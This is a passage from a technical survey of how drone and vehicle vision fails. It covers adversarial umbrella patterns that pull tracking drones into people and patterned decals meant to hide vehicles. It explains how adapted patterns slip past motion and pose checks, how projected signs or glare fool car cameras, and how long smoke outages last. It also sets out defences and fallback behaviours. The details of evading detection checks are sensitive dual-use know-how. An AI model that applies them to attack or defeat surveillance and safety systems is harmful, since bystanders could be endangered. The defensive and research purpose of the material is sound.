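The samples are small, and six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%. Still, a plain black umbrella produced no reaction in ten tests, so the umbrella alone did not confuse the drones. The remote controller's screen also showed the Mini 4 Pro's tracking box locked onto a small part of the pattern. In that flight, the drone moved forward at 5 metres a second while descending at 2.5. The team caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and struck a HoverAir with the umbrella.

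The crash results probably depend on more than the tracker. According to DroneXL (2026), a trade publication, the HoverAir X1 has no obstacle sensors, so it has nothing else on board to check the camera against. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones also lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on tracking quality. Both started only about 2 metres away, so they had little distance to cover.

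Only one of the printed umbrellas worked on the commercial drones. It carried the basic pattern against MixFormer, one of the four trackers, and this pattern looks roughly like a standing person. It likely worked because basic patterns transfer better to other trackers. In the team's tests, they scored 13.1% on average against trackers they were not computed for. Progressive patterns, the design that pulled the hand-carried drone all the way in, transferred worst, at 4.0%. Another umbrella with similar colours failed on all three drones, which suggests that colour alone does not explain the success.

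In filmed tests, the umbrellas worked well up to 20 metres, about the maximum distance from which comparable consumer drones follow a person, and some still had an effect at 30 to 40 metres. In simulation, the effect changed little when the umbrella pointed up to 10 degrees away from the drone but was much weaker at 30 degrees.

### The defences tried and the makers' responses

Xie and colleagues tested three published checks for manipulated images. PercepGuard examines the last ten bounding boxes and raises an alarm if their shape and movement do not fit a pedestrian. VOGUES compares the tracker's output with that of a separate detector and a program that estimates the person's pose. VisionGuard checks for abrupt changes in the vehicle's own motion.

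The table shows how often the first two raised an alarm, averaged over the four trackers. For the last column, the team computed patterns that also passed the check.

| Check | Normal tracking | Plain umbrella | FlyTrap | FlyTrap adapted to the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard works reasonably well until the attacker prepares for it. VOGUES still raised an alarm in about half of the tests with adapted attacks, but it raised one even more often for an ordinary umbrella. A drone set to stop at every alarm would therefore often lose track of people carrying umbrellas.

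VisionGuard failed instead because FlyTrap makes the person appear to walk away smoothly, so there is no jump in the drone's motion to detect. VisionGuard missed the attack at every setting tried, even those that caused false alarms during normal tracking. The test used a simulator and one attack sequence of about 13 seconds.

The adapted patterns remained almost as effective against trackers, but they required knowledge of both the tracker and the check. The team tested them on recorded video and did not show that they work on a commercial drone. The umbrella that did work on one was not adapted to any check. The results show that an informed attacker can evade these defences, but a less informed one might not be able to.

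Xie and colleagues know of no adversarial training method designed for single-object trackers. Another defence cleans each frame before tracking, but it needs so much computation that a drone could lose its target while waiting for the result.

The team reported the flaw to both makers, DJI and HoverAir, according to UC Irvine, the researchers' university, and *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own* (Magill, 2026). DJI told the news site Military.com that it had received the findings, but declined to comment on the uses described, saying its products are not meant for military purposes (*What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, 2026). None of these accounts includes a reply from HoverAir or mentions a fix by either company. DroneXL argues that a software patch may not be enough, because the drone's design assumes that the size of the box indicates distance.

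### A patch can be easier to find than the vehicle

Van Etten asked whether a patch that hides an object might still reveal the object's presence by being detectable itself. He pasted ten patches from earlier studies onto satellite images and trained a detector to find the patches. The detector reached an F1 score of 0.999, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision and recall at one confidence threshold.

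He then computed 24 new patches against a vehicle detector for VisDrone, a collection of drone images from Chinese cities. The patches lowered the detector's average F1 for cars, vans, trucks and buses from 0.55 to 0.38. But a second detector, trained on ten of the patches, found patches with an average F1 of 0.68, so on average the patches were easier to detect than the vehicles had been without them.

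Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to detect, while barely noticeable patches usually had little effect. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to hide, since a drone could run a patch detector alongside its normal detector.

Two black-and-white patches were an exception, reducing the vehicle score to 0.25 and 0.38 while the patch detector scored only 0.13 and 0.12 on them. Van Etten suspects that they differed too much from the ten patches used for training. Patch detectors are therefore also vulnerable to distribution shift, and a defender would have to keep retraining them, much as Humphreys expects with dazzle paint. All of these patches were digital overlays, so the experiment did not test how well either the hiding or the detection would work with printed patches.

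A pattern can look harmless to passers-by even when a program trained to find it can detect it easily. Xie and colleagues showed pictures of nine umbrellas to 200 participants, and only 10 chose the FlyTrap umbrella as the most suspicious.

### What happens when someone prints the pattern

RAND, an American research organisation, has questioned whether patch attacks are feasible in real operations. Gavin Hartnett and colleagues there printed patches and tested them on detectors for overhead images. According to a summary by Shrestha and colleagues, the RAND team found the attack substantially harder from overhead than in the conditions studied before, and concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier research suggested. Woo and Lee also found a large gap between digital and printed patches for aerial vehicle detection. However, Du and colleagues installed patches on and near cars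 and reported that the attack also worked in the physical world.

Shrestha and colleagues accounted for the limits of printing when they calculated the pattern. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours and found that the reproduced colours were on average 46% less vivid than the requested ones. They also limited the pattern to a flat part of the vehicle and removed detail too fine for the camera to record. At their assumed resolution of 5.6 centimetres of ground per pixel, a 2-metre decal spans only about 36 pixels.

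They tested the decals in simulated aerial images and compared each result with that of an ordinary decal of the same size. Any large object on a roof can disturb a detector, so this comparison isolates the effect of the computed pattern. The table shows the share of vehicles that each detector found without a decal but missed with one.

| Detector | Computed decal | Ordinary decal |
|---|---|---|
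| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% |

The computed pattern raised the miss rate by less than two percentage points over an ordinary decal, even for RetinaNet, whose internal workings the team used to make it. Studies that report only the raw miss rate may therefore overstate the pattern's effect by including misses that any decal would cause. Some segmentation models were much more vulnerable to the computed pattern. DeepLabv3-R101 failed on 76.8% of the vehicles with the computed decal and 17.3% with the ordinary one.

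The decal worked best when the camera was low and almost directly overhead. When the camera looked almost straight down, the decal defeated one segmentation model, SegFormer-B0, in 69.1% of cases at 19 to 30 metres but in only 3.6% at 50 to 63 metres. Over all heights, the success rate fell from 28.9% when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees.

For the physical test, the team photographed the die-cast models with and without printed decals. In the 21 pairs of photographs that matched the simulated range of heights, the decal never hid the vehicle. If the true success rate were 13.3%, there would still be a 5% chance of 21 failures in a row (0.867^21), so the team gives 13.3% as an upper bound. The test therefore does not rule out the 12.1% that the team's simulation predicted.

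Even this bound may be too low. The calculation treats the 21 pairs as independent, but they come from only seven camera positions. With seven independent trials, the same method would give a bound of about 35%. The only physical success came from a closer view that the team excluded because it lay outside the simulated range. Shrestha and colleagues also warn against applying the bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

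### Why the umbrella worked where the decals did not

Doubts about hiding vehicles remain despite the umbrella results, because the umbrella's task was easier. It covers much of the person the drone is following, at distances of 2 to 12 metres. The decal covered only about 18% of the box truck's roof and had to work from 20 metres or more. Unlike the roof decal, the umbrella can also be turned towards the drone.

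Decals and FlyTrap also rely on different errors. A decal must stop a detector from finding a vehicle that is still mostly visible. FlyTrap only has to make a tracker that is already set to follow something there prefer one part of the umbrella over the rest. Even a fairly small error then moves the drone closer, where its camera captures more of the pattern.

FlyTrap is therefore a real but unreliable countermeasure for someone followed at close range by one of the tested drones. It is not evidence that a patterned roof would protect a truck from a military drone, which the truck's owner probably cannot buy and study. Xie and colleagues argue that an attacker could buy and study a consumer drone, then compute a better pattern.

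The one umbrella that worked on unknown software was also partly a decoy. A calculation produced its pattern, but the pattern resembled a standing person, which probably helped it work on unfamiliar trackers. Trackers trained to follow people may have different hidden weaknesses, but they all have to respond to a human shape.

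## How long the loss of detection lasts

A detector's average score in smoke or glare does not show how long a drone goes without its target. A detector that misses the target in half its frames may lose it for a tenth of a second at a time or for a full minute. The difference matters because a tracker can bridge a short gap by predicting where the target will be. Few researchers have published durations, and most of them timed something other than the outage, such as a smoke source, a camera's exposure control or a projector.

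### The parts of an outage

An outage lasts from the loss of a usable detection until its return. It begins when a cloud's transmittance falls too low for the detector or a light saturates the sensor. Once the view clears, the camera may need a moment to readjust its exposure, and the software then has to find the object again. At the start of the outage, the tracker can still predict the object's position from its last known speed and direction, so the drone is without a position only for the remainder:

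time without a position = blocked time + camera recovery + search time − prediction time

Suppose smoke blocks the view for 8 seconds, the camera takes 0.5 seconds to recover and the search takes 1 second (these numbers are invented). The outage is 9.5 seconds. If the tracker can predict the object's position for the first 2 seconds, the drone has no usable position for the other 7.5 seconds. If the prediction lasts longer than the outage, the drone is never without a usable position.

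Predictions become less accurate over time because objects change speed and direction. A simple tracker predicts a car's position as if its speed will stay constant. If the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the prediction is off by 1.5 metres after one second and 6 metres after two, because the error grows with the square of the time. A tracker that searches only within 6 metres of the predicted position would lose this car after two seconds. It could predict the position of a parked truck for much longer, provided the drone measures its own movement accurately.

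Blocking the drone's view for longer also makes the search longer. A car moving at 10 metres a second can be up to 20 metres from its last known position after 2 seconds and up to 85 metres away after 8.5 seconds, which gives the drone 18 times as much area to search. The car may also have left the picture, because a drone hovering at 50 metres with an 80-degree view straight down sees only about 42 metres to each side.

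How long smoke blocks detection depends on the detector as well as the smoke. If a cloud's optical depth starts at 6 and halves every 10 seconds, a detector that works below an optical depth of 2 would detect the object again after about 16 seconds. A fog-trained detector that works below 4 would do so after about 6 seconds.

These calculations apply to smoke and bright light, which are temporary. Todd Humphreys expects the effect of dazzle paint to last longer, until developers retrain the model, according to RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* (2026).

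### A cloud can last much longer than the outage

A drone flying at 12 metres a second through a cloud 24 metres across is inside it for 2 seconds, even if the cloud lasts several minutes. With the same invented times for recovery, search and prediction as before, the drone is without a position for 1.5 seconds.

However, the camera may lose the object before the drone enters the cloud. A drone flying level towards an object on the far side loses sight of it as soon as the cloud comes between them. If that happens when the drone is 60 metres in front of the cloud, the object is blocked for 7 seconds instead of 2. The cloud might never block the view of a drone looking down from high above.

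The outage can also end early if the object or the cloud moves. A car driving at 10 metres a second crosses a 24-metre cloud in 2.4 seconds. If the wind carries the cloud along at 4 metres a second and no new smoke replaces it, the cloud passes a fixed line of sight in 6 seconds. The cloud's lifetime is a fair guide to how long the view is blocked mainly when the object and the smoke both stay still and the drone cannot find a clear angle.

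The total blocked time can mislead too. Suppose patchy smoke hides a car for 8 seconds in total, in eight separate one-second gaps. A tracker that can predict the car's position for 2 seconds follows it through all eight, even if the camera needs half a second to readjust after each gap. If the 8 seconds are continuous, the tracker loses the car. Researchers judging a smoke screen therefore need the length of each gap as well as the share of time the smoke blocks the view.

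### What the smoke trials timed

Military researchers have long measured smoke screens with instruments on the ground. *Obscuration effects of smoke clouds* describes the German research institute FGAN-FfO's part in a US trial in Florida in May 1993. The team aimed two thermal cameras at targets about 600 metres away and fired two laser rangefinders every 4 seconds. Readings that far apart can time an outage only roughly, because if two shots in a row fail, the smoke may have blocked the laser for anything from 4 to 12 seconds.

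Sánchez Oliveros, Santa-María Sánchez and Rosique Pérez (2009), in *Field trials for determining the visible and infrared transmittance of screening smoke*, measured screens about 30 metres wide and 5 metres high. Transmittance was below about 0.1 in visible light and about 0.3 in the infrared, or optical depths of at least 2.3 and about 1.2. As such a screen thins, a thermal camera would probably regain its view before an ordinary one, so the same cloud can block a drone's two cameras for different lengths of time. The researchers report that the screens worked for as long as they persisted and that wind speed was decisive, so the duration measured in one trial is a poor guide to how long a screen will last in different weather.

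A drone flying at 12 metres a second would cross the 30-metre width in 2.5 seconds, and one flying above 5 metres would pass over the screen.

In August 2026, the US Army tested a newer obscurant at Aberdeen Proving Ground, meant to block radar as well as visible and infrared light. New Atlas' *New Army smokescreen disables radar tracking, infrared and more* (2026) reports that the radar signatures of fixed targets dropped as the cloud formed. The test was partly meant to measure how quickly the cloud could suppress tracking. An engineer on the project speaks of giving soldiers "critical time", but the article gives no duration, and the test did not include a drone camera.

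Cameras can also record how smoke changes over time. *FireDesmoke* (2026) used fixed cameras to film an outdoor fire at a fire department's training ground, and estimated the smoke's transmittance at every pixel by comparing each smoky frame with a clear reference picture of the same view. Firelight kept changing the camera's exposure, which could look like a change in the smoke, so the researchers estimated exposure separately for each frame.

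The same method could show how long each part of a view stays below a chosen transmittance, but the team used it to make training images for software that removes smoke. The method also needs a fixed view, which a moving drone doesn't have.

One drone did fly in real plumes, but to sample the smoke. In *Atmospheric aerosol diagnostics with UAV-based holographic imaging and computer vision* (2023), researchers at the University of Minnesota used commercial smoke devices sold as emitting smoke for about 90 seconds. The plumes grew to 50 to 75 metres long, depending on the wind. A drone flying the full length of such a plume at 12 metres a second would be inside it for about 4 to 6 seconds.

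### How quickly a camera recovers from bright light

The clearest measurement of camera recovery comes from a laboratory test of a car camera. In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015) used a Mobileye C2-270, a driver-assistance camera that sits behind the windscreen. They pointed it at a light source in front of a black curtain and filmed what happened when the light came on. The dark background made the camera as sensitive to the light as possible.

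The researchers counted the pixels at each grey level in every frame and compared the counts with those of the first frame. They measured "blinding time" from when the similarity first dropped to when it first rose again. In the test they describe in detail, an infrared source in a dark room was on for about 5 seconds, and the picture returned to normal 0.3 seconds after the light went off. Most of the 5.3 seconds they report is therefore the time they left the light on.

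White light disturbed the picture for 0.37 to 1.67 seconds, depending on the conditions. Petit and colleagues list the time for a laser as infinite because the camera did not recover from the beam. That entry alone does not show whether the beam damaged the sensor or only kept it saturated. However, a later paper on a related Mobileye camera cites the work as evidence of permanent damage.

Recovery takes time because the camera corrects its exposure in steps. Suppose a bright light has made the camera cut its exposure to a tenth of the right value. If each new frame multiplies the exposure by the square root of the factor by which it still falls short, the exposure rises to 32% of the right value after one frame, 56% after two and 93% after five, which takes 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. Larger steps would be faster, but Petit and colleagues note that a control loop that reacts too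 fast makes the brightness unstable.

Lovisotto and colleagues saw a similar delay when they projected colours onto a stop sign. Their camera needed several frames to settle after each colour appeared, so they left 10 frames without a projection between colours. That would be a third of a second at 30 frames a second, but they chose it as a safe margin and did not measure the recovery time.

A return to normal brightness does not prove that detection has returned. Petit and colleagues' measure ignores where the light and dark pixels are, so a picture cut into pieces and rearranged would still score as a perfect match. They did not measure how long the camera's software took to recognise a car or a pedestrian again.

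If drone cameras recover about as fast, exposure adjustment would add little to a smoke outage that already lasts several seconds. Smoke usually thins gradually, so the camera may also readjust while the view is still clearing. A flash of light ends abruptly, so recovery would make up a larger share of the outage. Each new flash could restart that recovery.

### How briefly a false object has to appear

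Other researchers have timed the opposite error, in which a camera reports an object that isn't there. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera Using a Projector* (2021), Nassi, Nassi and colleagues drove a car at about 25 kilometres an hour towards a screen showing a projected road sign. The car had a Mobileye 630 PRO, which warns the driver but does not steer or brake. Projecting the sign for 100 milliseconds was enough to make the device report it. Shorter projections failed, probably because of the camera's frame rate.

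In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) studied such brief displays on the Mobileye 630 and a Tesla Model X, which can brake by itself. *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by “phantoms”*, the security company Kaspersky's report on a 2021 talk about the work, gives thresholds of about 125 milliseconds for Mobileye and 400 for Tesla. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 2 metres in the shorter time and nearly 7 in the longer.

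The published figures for the Tesla disagree. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues claim on their project page that a stop sign shown for 125 milliseconds on a digital billboard stopped the car, but their detailed results support a longer time. The Tesla recognised every projected sign that lasted more than 416 milliseconds, or ten frames of the team's projector, and the sign in the billboard demonstration lasted 500 milliseconds. Shorter displays may work some of the time.

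None of these figures measures how long the error lasts. The Tesla stopped in the road because of a sign that had been visible for half a second, so the reaction outlasted the display. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), a projector shows false lane lines throughout an 8-second attack window. The researchers chose that duration in advance, so it doesn't measure how long the car's vision failed.

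The thresholds also affect how fast a drone can find a lost object. Kaspersky explains that cars wait for an object to persist so that they don't react to dirt on a lens. A drone that waited 0.4 seconds before accepting any detection would ignore most very brief false objects, but would add at least 0.4 seconds to the search after every real outage. In patchy smoke, it might never accept an object that is visible for less than 0.4 seconds at a time.

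### The durations side by side

The figures below time different events, so they can't be added together or averaged.

| Source and year | Platform | Conditions | What the clock timed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petit and colleagues, 2015 | Car camera (Mobileye C2-270) | Dark laboratory, infrared light | Light going off to normal brightness | 0.3 s |
| Petit and colleagues, 2015 | Same camera | Same test | Whole disturbance, including about 5 s with the light on | 5.3 s |
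| Petit and colleagues, 2015 | Same camera | Laboratory, white light | First change in the picture to first sign of recovery | 0.37–1.67 s |
| Nassi, Nassi and colleagues, 2021 | Moving car with Mobileye 630 PRO | Road sign projected on a screen | Shortest display that caused a false report | 0.1 s |
| Kaspersky, on a 2021 talk | Tesla Model X | Brief false images | Display needed for recognition (second-hand figure) | About 0.4 s |
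| Ungureanu and Spînu, 2026 | DJI Tello drone | Indoor flight, face briefly hidden | Time to find the face again | Within 2 s in 89% of cases |
| *Atmospheric aerosol diagnostics*, 2023 | Smoke device on the ground | Open field | Emission of smoke (product figure) | About 90 s |

Only Ungureanu and Spînu's result shows how long a drone took to find its target again. The target was a face indoors, which is large in the picture and cannot go far. A drone would have more trouble finding one truck among many on a road.

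### The missing test over real smoke

A brief search turned up no published trial that released particles in front of a flying drone and timed how long its detector lost the object. It also turned up no manufacturers' screening times that could serve instead, and such figures would describe the cloud rather than the detector's performance.

A2I2-Haze comes closest to measuring how long detection is lost. Narayanan and colleagues recorded drone video and smoke transmittance on synchronised clocks, but they scored detectors on individual images. Running a detector over the original video could show how long each vehicle went undetected, if someone first marked the frames in which the vehicle was in the camera's field of view. However, the drone flew a fixed grid and kept turning towards the centre of the site rather than following anything, so the video could not show how long a drone relying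 on those detections would take to find the vehicle again.

The DoubleStar flights with false obstacles do not fill the gap either, because they did not time a loss of detection.

A direct test would have a drone follow a moving vehicle through smoke while instruments recorded transmittance along the camera's line of sight. Researchers would note when the detector lost the vehicle, when the tracker's prediction became too inaccurate to use, and when the drone found the right vehicle again. They would also need to fly the same route in clear air, because detectors sometimes lose small vehicles without smoke, and those losses should not be attributed to it.

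## Software checks and safe behaviour when the image cannot be trusted

Software can guard against false detections without a new sensor. It can paint over suspicious patches, use a detector trained to resist them, check whether a tracked object moves plausibly, or measure whether the picture is clear enough to use. Several of these defences do much worse against attackers who know about them. None restores a view that smoke has blocked, so a drone also needs a safe way to behave until it can see again.

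### Finding and masking suspicious patches

A masking defence finds a suspicious patch, paints over it and passes the altered picture to the detector. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways to find the patch. *Segment and Complete* (2021) trains a neural network to do it. Jedi looks for regions whose pixel values are unusually hard to predict (high entropy). PAD looks for regions that share little information with their surroundings and compress differently, and it outperformed the other two in earlier tests. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh) describes repainting the suspect region with average pixel values or smoothing out its abrupt changes.

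An attacker who knows that a network is searching the image for patches can compute one that the network misses. Compressing the picture to destroy the pattern's fine detail isn't reliable either, because attackers already make printed patches smooth so that they survive blurring.

Masking works best when the patch is small. Masking a roof decal would leave most of the truck visible, but masking the FlyTrap umbrella would also hide most of the person. The drone would probably lose its target, which is still safer than flying into the umbrella. But someone could hide by using a large pattern that triggers the mask, even if the pattern would not have fooled the detector.

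### Training the detector to resist patterns

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. At each step, a program looks for the pattern P that does the most harm to the current detector, then adjusts the detector's weights θ to reduce that harm:

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ max over P of L(θ, x ⊕ P) ]

L is the detector's error on picture x with the pattern added, E is the average over the training pictures, and θ* is the resulting set of weights. Searching for P slows training, but the finished detector runs as fast as before.

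This training can make the detector less accurate on ordinary pictures. The loss was small in the stop-sign tests, but Wang and colleagues cite losses of up to 20% in other work. They also cite one defence for object detectors that lowered mAP on clean pictures by 36%. The defender also has to anticipate the kind of attack, as *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out.

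ARMOR, the defence that Wang and colleagues propose, avoids the search for the worst pattern. It trains an aerial car detector in three phases:

1. Train on ordinary pictures from the site.
2. Black out everything outside the hand-drawn boxes and place patches of random pixels on the cars, so that the detector has to rely on the visible parts of each car.
3. Add the ordinary pictures back, so that the detector does not learn to report anything that isn't black as a car.

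The defence needs no labels beyond the usual bounding boxes, and the team used fewer than 1,000 training images per dataset. The main tests used a fixed camera above a street and patches on car roofs. The detector's confidence on cars without patches stayed above 0.90, and its confidence under attack was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences. The tests included printed patches and patches computed with full knowledge of the defence.

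These results are encouraging, but higher confidence helps a drone only if it crosses the detection threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a rise from 0.30 to 0.62 restores the detection, but an equal rise from 0.10 to 0.42 does not. The team also left out partly hidden cars, which a moving drone often encounters.

Some defences offer a mathematical guarantee. One is ObjectSeeker, which, according to Wang and colleagues, fails against large or multiple patches. Another, randomised smoothing, runs the detector on thousands of noisy copies of each frame. In the stop-sign tests, YOLOv3 took 22 milliseconds per run on a laboratory computer. At that speed, 1,000 copies would take 22 seconds.

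### Checking that an object moves like its class

PercepGuard checks a detector's output using the boxes drawn around objects, without using the pixels. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues trained a small recurrent network, which processes a sequence one step at a time, to predict an object's class from only the positions and sizes of its boxes in driving videos. If the detector reports a person but the box moves like a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

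The team tested patches with patterns that made a detector classify cars as people. The patches measured up to 60 × 60 pixels in a 416 × 416 image, enough to cover the back of most cars in the videos. The table shows the share of successful misclassifications that PercepGuard caught.

| Attacker and pattern | Data used by the check | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Does not know the check, 60 × 60 patch | Boxes | 100% |
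| Knows the check, 20 × 20 patch | Boxes | 98.7% |
| Knows the check, 60 × 60 patch | Boxes | 85.7% |
| Knows the check, pattern over more than half the picture | Boxes | 42.4% |
| Knows the check, 60 × 60 patch (simulated driving) | Boxes and speeds | 99.4% |
| Same, and also falsifies both speed readings | Boxes and speeds | 72.7% |

The speed data helped because a patch can change a box's shape more easily than it can make a car on a motorway move like a pedestrian. Drones already estimate their own speed, so they could supply this data without a new sensor. But the design assumes a camera fixed to a car, whereas a drone tilts and often turns its camera separately, so developers would have to retrain the network.

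In road tests with a monitor or projector, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. It missed the other two, in which both vehicles were moving at 2 miles an hour, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. A hovering drone watching a slow or parked vehicle would face the same difficulty.

PercepGuard raised false alarms for about 5% of normal objects. If one tracked object in 1,000 is under attack, that means about 50 false alarms for each real one. Man and colleagues therefore recommend warning the vehicle's planning software instead of telling it to ignore the object. They also state that the check needs only five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. However, their main test videos had five frames a second, so five frames covered about a second. Objects move much less in 0.17 seconds, so the check may be less accurate.

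Later tests by other teams were less favourable. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) measured an F1 score of 0.78 for PercepGuard on its own set of 147 attack sequences. The paper's defence, which adds randomised patches to the image to expose hostile ones, scored between 0.81 and 0.83. In the LiDAR study that discusses adversarial training, the attack shifted boxes only slightly, and PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 scenes (1%), which is lower than the 5% false-alarm rate in the original test.

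PercepGuard cannot flag an object that the detector misses completely, because there is no bounding box to check. Smoke and patterns that hide a vehicle both cause this kind of error.

### When false movement is smooth

A pattern that moves smoothly can pass a motion check. Suppose a person stands still 10 metres from a drone, and a pattern makes the tracking box around them shrink as if they were walking away at 1.5 metres a second. The drone moves forward at that speed to keep its distance, and after 6 seconds it is 1 metre from the person. A motion check has to accept the shrinking box because people sometimes walk away, so it can only limit how fast the pattern pulls the drone in.

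FlyTrap got past VisionGuard, which predicts a vehicle's next movement from its recent ones and raises an alarm when its prediction errors build up. FlyTrap patterns adapted to PercepGuard rarely set off that check either. *VisionGuard* (2024) records tests against nine attacks, in simulation and physical settings, so VisionGuard may still be useful against patterns that work only intermittently.

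*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attacker who knows about its pose-based check needs image changes 30 times as strong as those in earlier attacks on trackers. This hinders attacks that must stay faint, but a printed umbrella need not be faint and can replace every pixel it covers. In the FlyTrap tests, the check made the attack harder but did not stop it.

PhySense, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), also checks for consistency. The team tested it on recorded datasets and in real driving, and claims that it withstands attackers who know how it works. Xie and colleagues argue that an umbrella could imitate the behaviour it looks for, but did not test this. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier to spot inconsistencies between successive frames and between cameras with overlapping views. A drone with a single forward camera could use only the comparison between frames.

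Geometry offers another check on a drone that knows its height and camera angle. On flat ground:

distance = height / tan(angle below the horizon)

From a drone 5 metres up, the feet of a person 10 metres away along the ground appear 27 degrees below the horizon. At a distance of 4 metres, they appear 51 degrees below it. If the shrunken box still indicates 10 metres when the angle indicates 4, the drone should stop. Slopes would cause errors, as would an umbrella that hides the person's feet, so this check needs flight tests before anyone relies on it.

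### What waiting for more frames costs

Zhou and colleagues note that projected patterns can be brief and can change from moment to moment. A drone, like the cars described earlier, could therefore act only on detections that persist. At 30 frames a second, a rule that requires an object to appear in ten frames rejects a false object shown for only four. It also delays every true detection by a third of a second, during which a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 5 metres.

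The delay is longer when the detector sometimes misses the object. If it finds a real object in 80% of frames, independently each time, getting ten detections in a row takes 42 frames on average, which is 1.4 seconds or 21 metres of flight. Accepting any ten detections within 15 frames cuts the average to about 13 frames, or a little over 6 metres.

Someone who knows the rule can exploit either version. One missed detection in every ten frames stops the strict rule from ever confirming an object. The looser rule tolerates such gaps, but it would accept a false object shown twice for five frames within half a second. Neither version helps against a printed pattern, which stays in view for as long as its owner wants.

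Trackers also keep a lost object for a certain number of frames without a new detection, which *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) calls the "reserved age". The paper's proposed alarm counts only faults that last longer than this, since the tracker can bridge shorter ones. A long reserved age prevents needless alarms in patchy smoke, but it lets the drone act on an old prediction for longer.

Ten frames are weak evidence if they all show nearly the same view. At 15 metres a second, a drone circling an object 50 metres away changes its viewing angle by only about 6 degrees in a third of a second. In indoor tests, Schack and colleagues found that a printed patch kept working when they tilted it by up to about 40 degrees. It failed when they turned it by more than 20 degrees in the plane of the picture, or when overexposure washed out its colours. To change its viewing angle by 40 degrees, the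 drone would have to fly 35 metres around the object, which takes 2.3 seconds. The tests used one patch, one detector and one static scene, so a different pattern might still work from the new angle.

### Recognising a blind camera

A detector may output no boxes because the road is empty or because smoke blocks the camera's view. The drone's software has to distinguish "no vehicle here" from "cannot tell", and the detector's confidence scores do not help when there are no boxes to score.

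Image measurements can help detect when the view is obscured. A large share of pixels at the maximum value suggests glare, while low contrast and few trackable features suggest smoke or fog. The software should measure these around the object's expected position, because an average over the whole frame can hide a local change. For example, if smoke covers a car and its surroundings, an area of 40 × 40 pixels in a 640 × 360 frame, and raises the darkest values there by 130 grey levels, the average over the whole frame rises by less than one level.

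Plain road has low contrast even in clear air, so a better test compares the area with the same piece of ground a moment earlier, after correcting for the drone's movement. If road markings have vanished along with a tracked car, something is probably blocking the view, but if the markings are still sharp, the car may have driven away.

Such measures appear to have rarely been tested on drones. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), the closest work on cars, combined an altered stop sign with sun glare in one test. The car's perception system gave no reliable output within the required safety margin, and small changes in the sun's height had large effects. A fixed brightness limit is therefore unlikely to predict when detection will fail.

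Image quality is also a poor guide to deliberate deception, since an adversarial pattern can appear in a sharp picture. Anyone who knows that the drone retreats when it detects glare can drive it away with a lamp. The alarm has still worked, because the drone is no longer flying near people without a usable image.

### Predicting where the object went

A drone that knows it is blind can predict the object's position for a while, provided it also tracks how uncertain the prediction is. In a simple model of movement, the uncertainty in each direction is:

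σ(t) = √(σ_p² + (σ_v t)² + (½ σ_a t²)²)

t is the time since the last detection, and σ_p, σ_v and σ_a are the uncertainties in position, speed and acceleration. The table sets these uncertainties to 1 m, 1 m/s and 1 m/s². The search area is a circle of radius 2σ, which contains the true position about 86% of the time if the errors follow a bell curve. The last column assumes one other similar car per 1,000 square metres.

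| Seconds without a view | Uncertainty σ | Search area | Other similar cars in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 m | 28 m² | 0.03 |
| 2 | 3 m | 113 m² | 0.1 |
| 4 | 9 m | 1,018 m² | 1 |
| 6 | 19 m | 4,536 m² | 4.5 |
| 10 | 51 m | 32,685 m² | 33 |

Two seconds after the drone loses sight of a car, a car that appears in the search area is probably the right one, but after four seconds the area is likely to contain a wrong one as well. A map of the roads would shrink the area, and comparing colour and shape would exclude some candidates, but many cars look alike from above and thin smoke changes their apparent colours.

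Resuming on the wrong object is the most serious risk for bystanders because the drone then appears to work normally. A police drone may follow someone with no connection to the case, and a drone carrying a weapon may kill such a person. Software should require stronger evidence the longer the outage lasts, and stop if two candidates fit about equally well. A prediction shows only where the object might be, so it should never by itself justify approaching a person or using a weapon.

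### Hold, climb, retreat, return or ask a person

Autopilots already have fallback behaviour for a lost radio link. According to Sharifi and colleagues, a small drone may hover, return home or make a forced landing, depending on its settings. The same actions are possible when the camera fails, but each has its own dangers.

Holding position keeps the drone from flying into something it cannot see, and suits a short outage. It depends on satellite positioning or a downward camera, and smoke may blind that camera too. A drone that loses both and drifts at 2 metres a second moves 20 metres in ten seconds, perhaps into a wall or a crowd. Hovering also drains the battery, and the drone could fall on people below if it runs out.

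Climbing can take the drone above a shallow layer of smoke and restore its view. But the drone may hit a branch, a cable or another aircraft on the way up, and smoke from a fire also rises. A fall from 50 metres releases five times as much energy as a fall from 10 metres, though air resistance reduces the difference on impact.

The drone can leave the cloud by retracing its recent path, which was free of obstacles moments earlier. This is often safer than continuing forward, because the far edge of the cloud may be much further away than the near one. But people or vehicles may have moved into the path since then, and a forward-facing camera cannot see them while the drone flies backwards.

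Returning home takes the drone away from the scene, but the longer route may pass over roads and people. Sharifi and colleagues write that most small drones rely on satellite positioning alone to return home, so jamming or false signals could send a blind drone off course. A forced landing ends the flight sooner, but the drone cannot check whether anyone is underneath.

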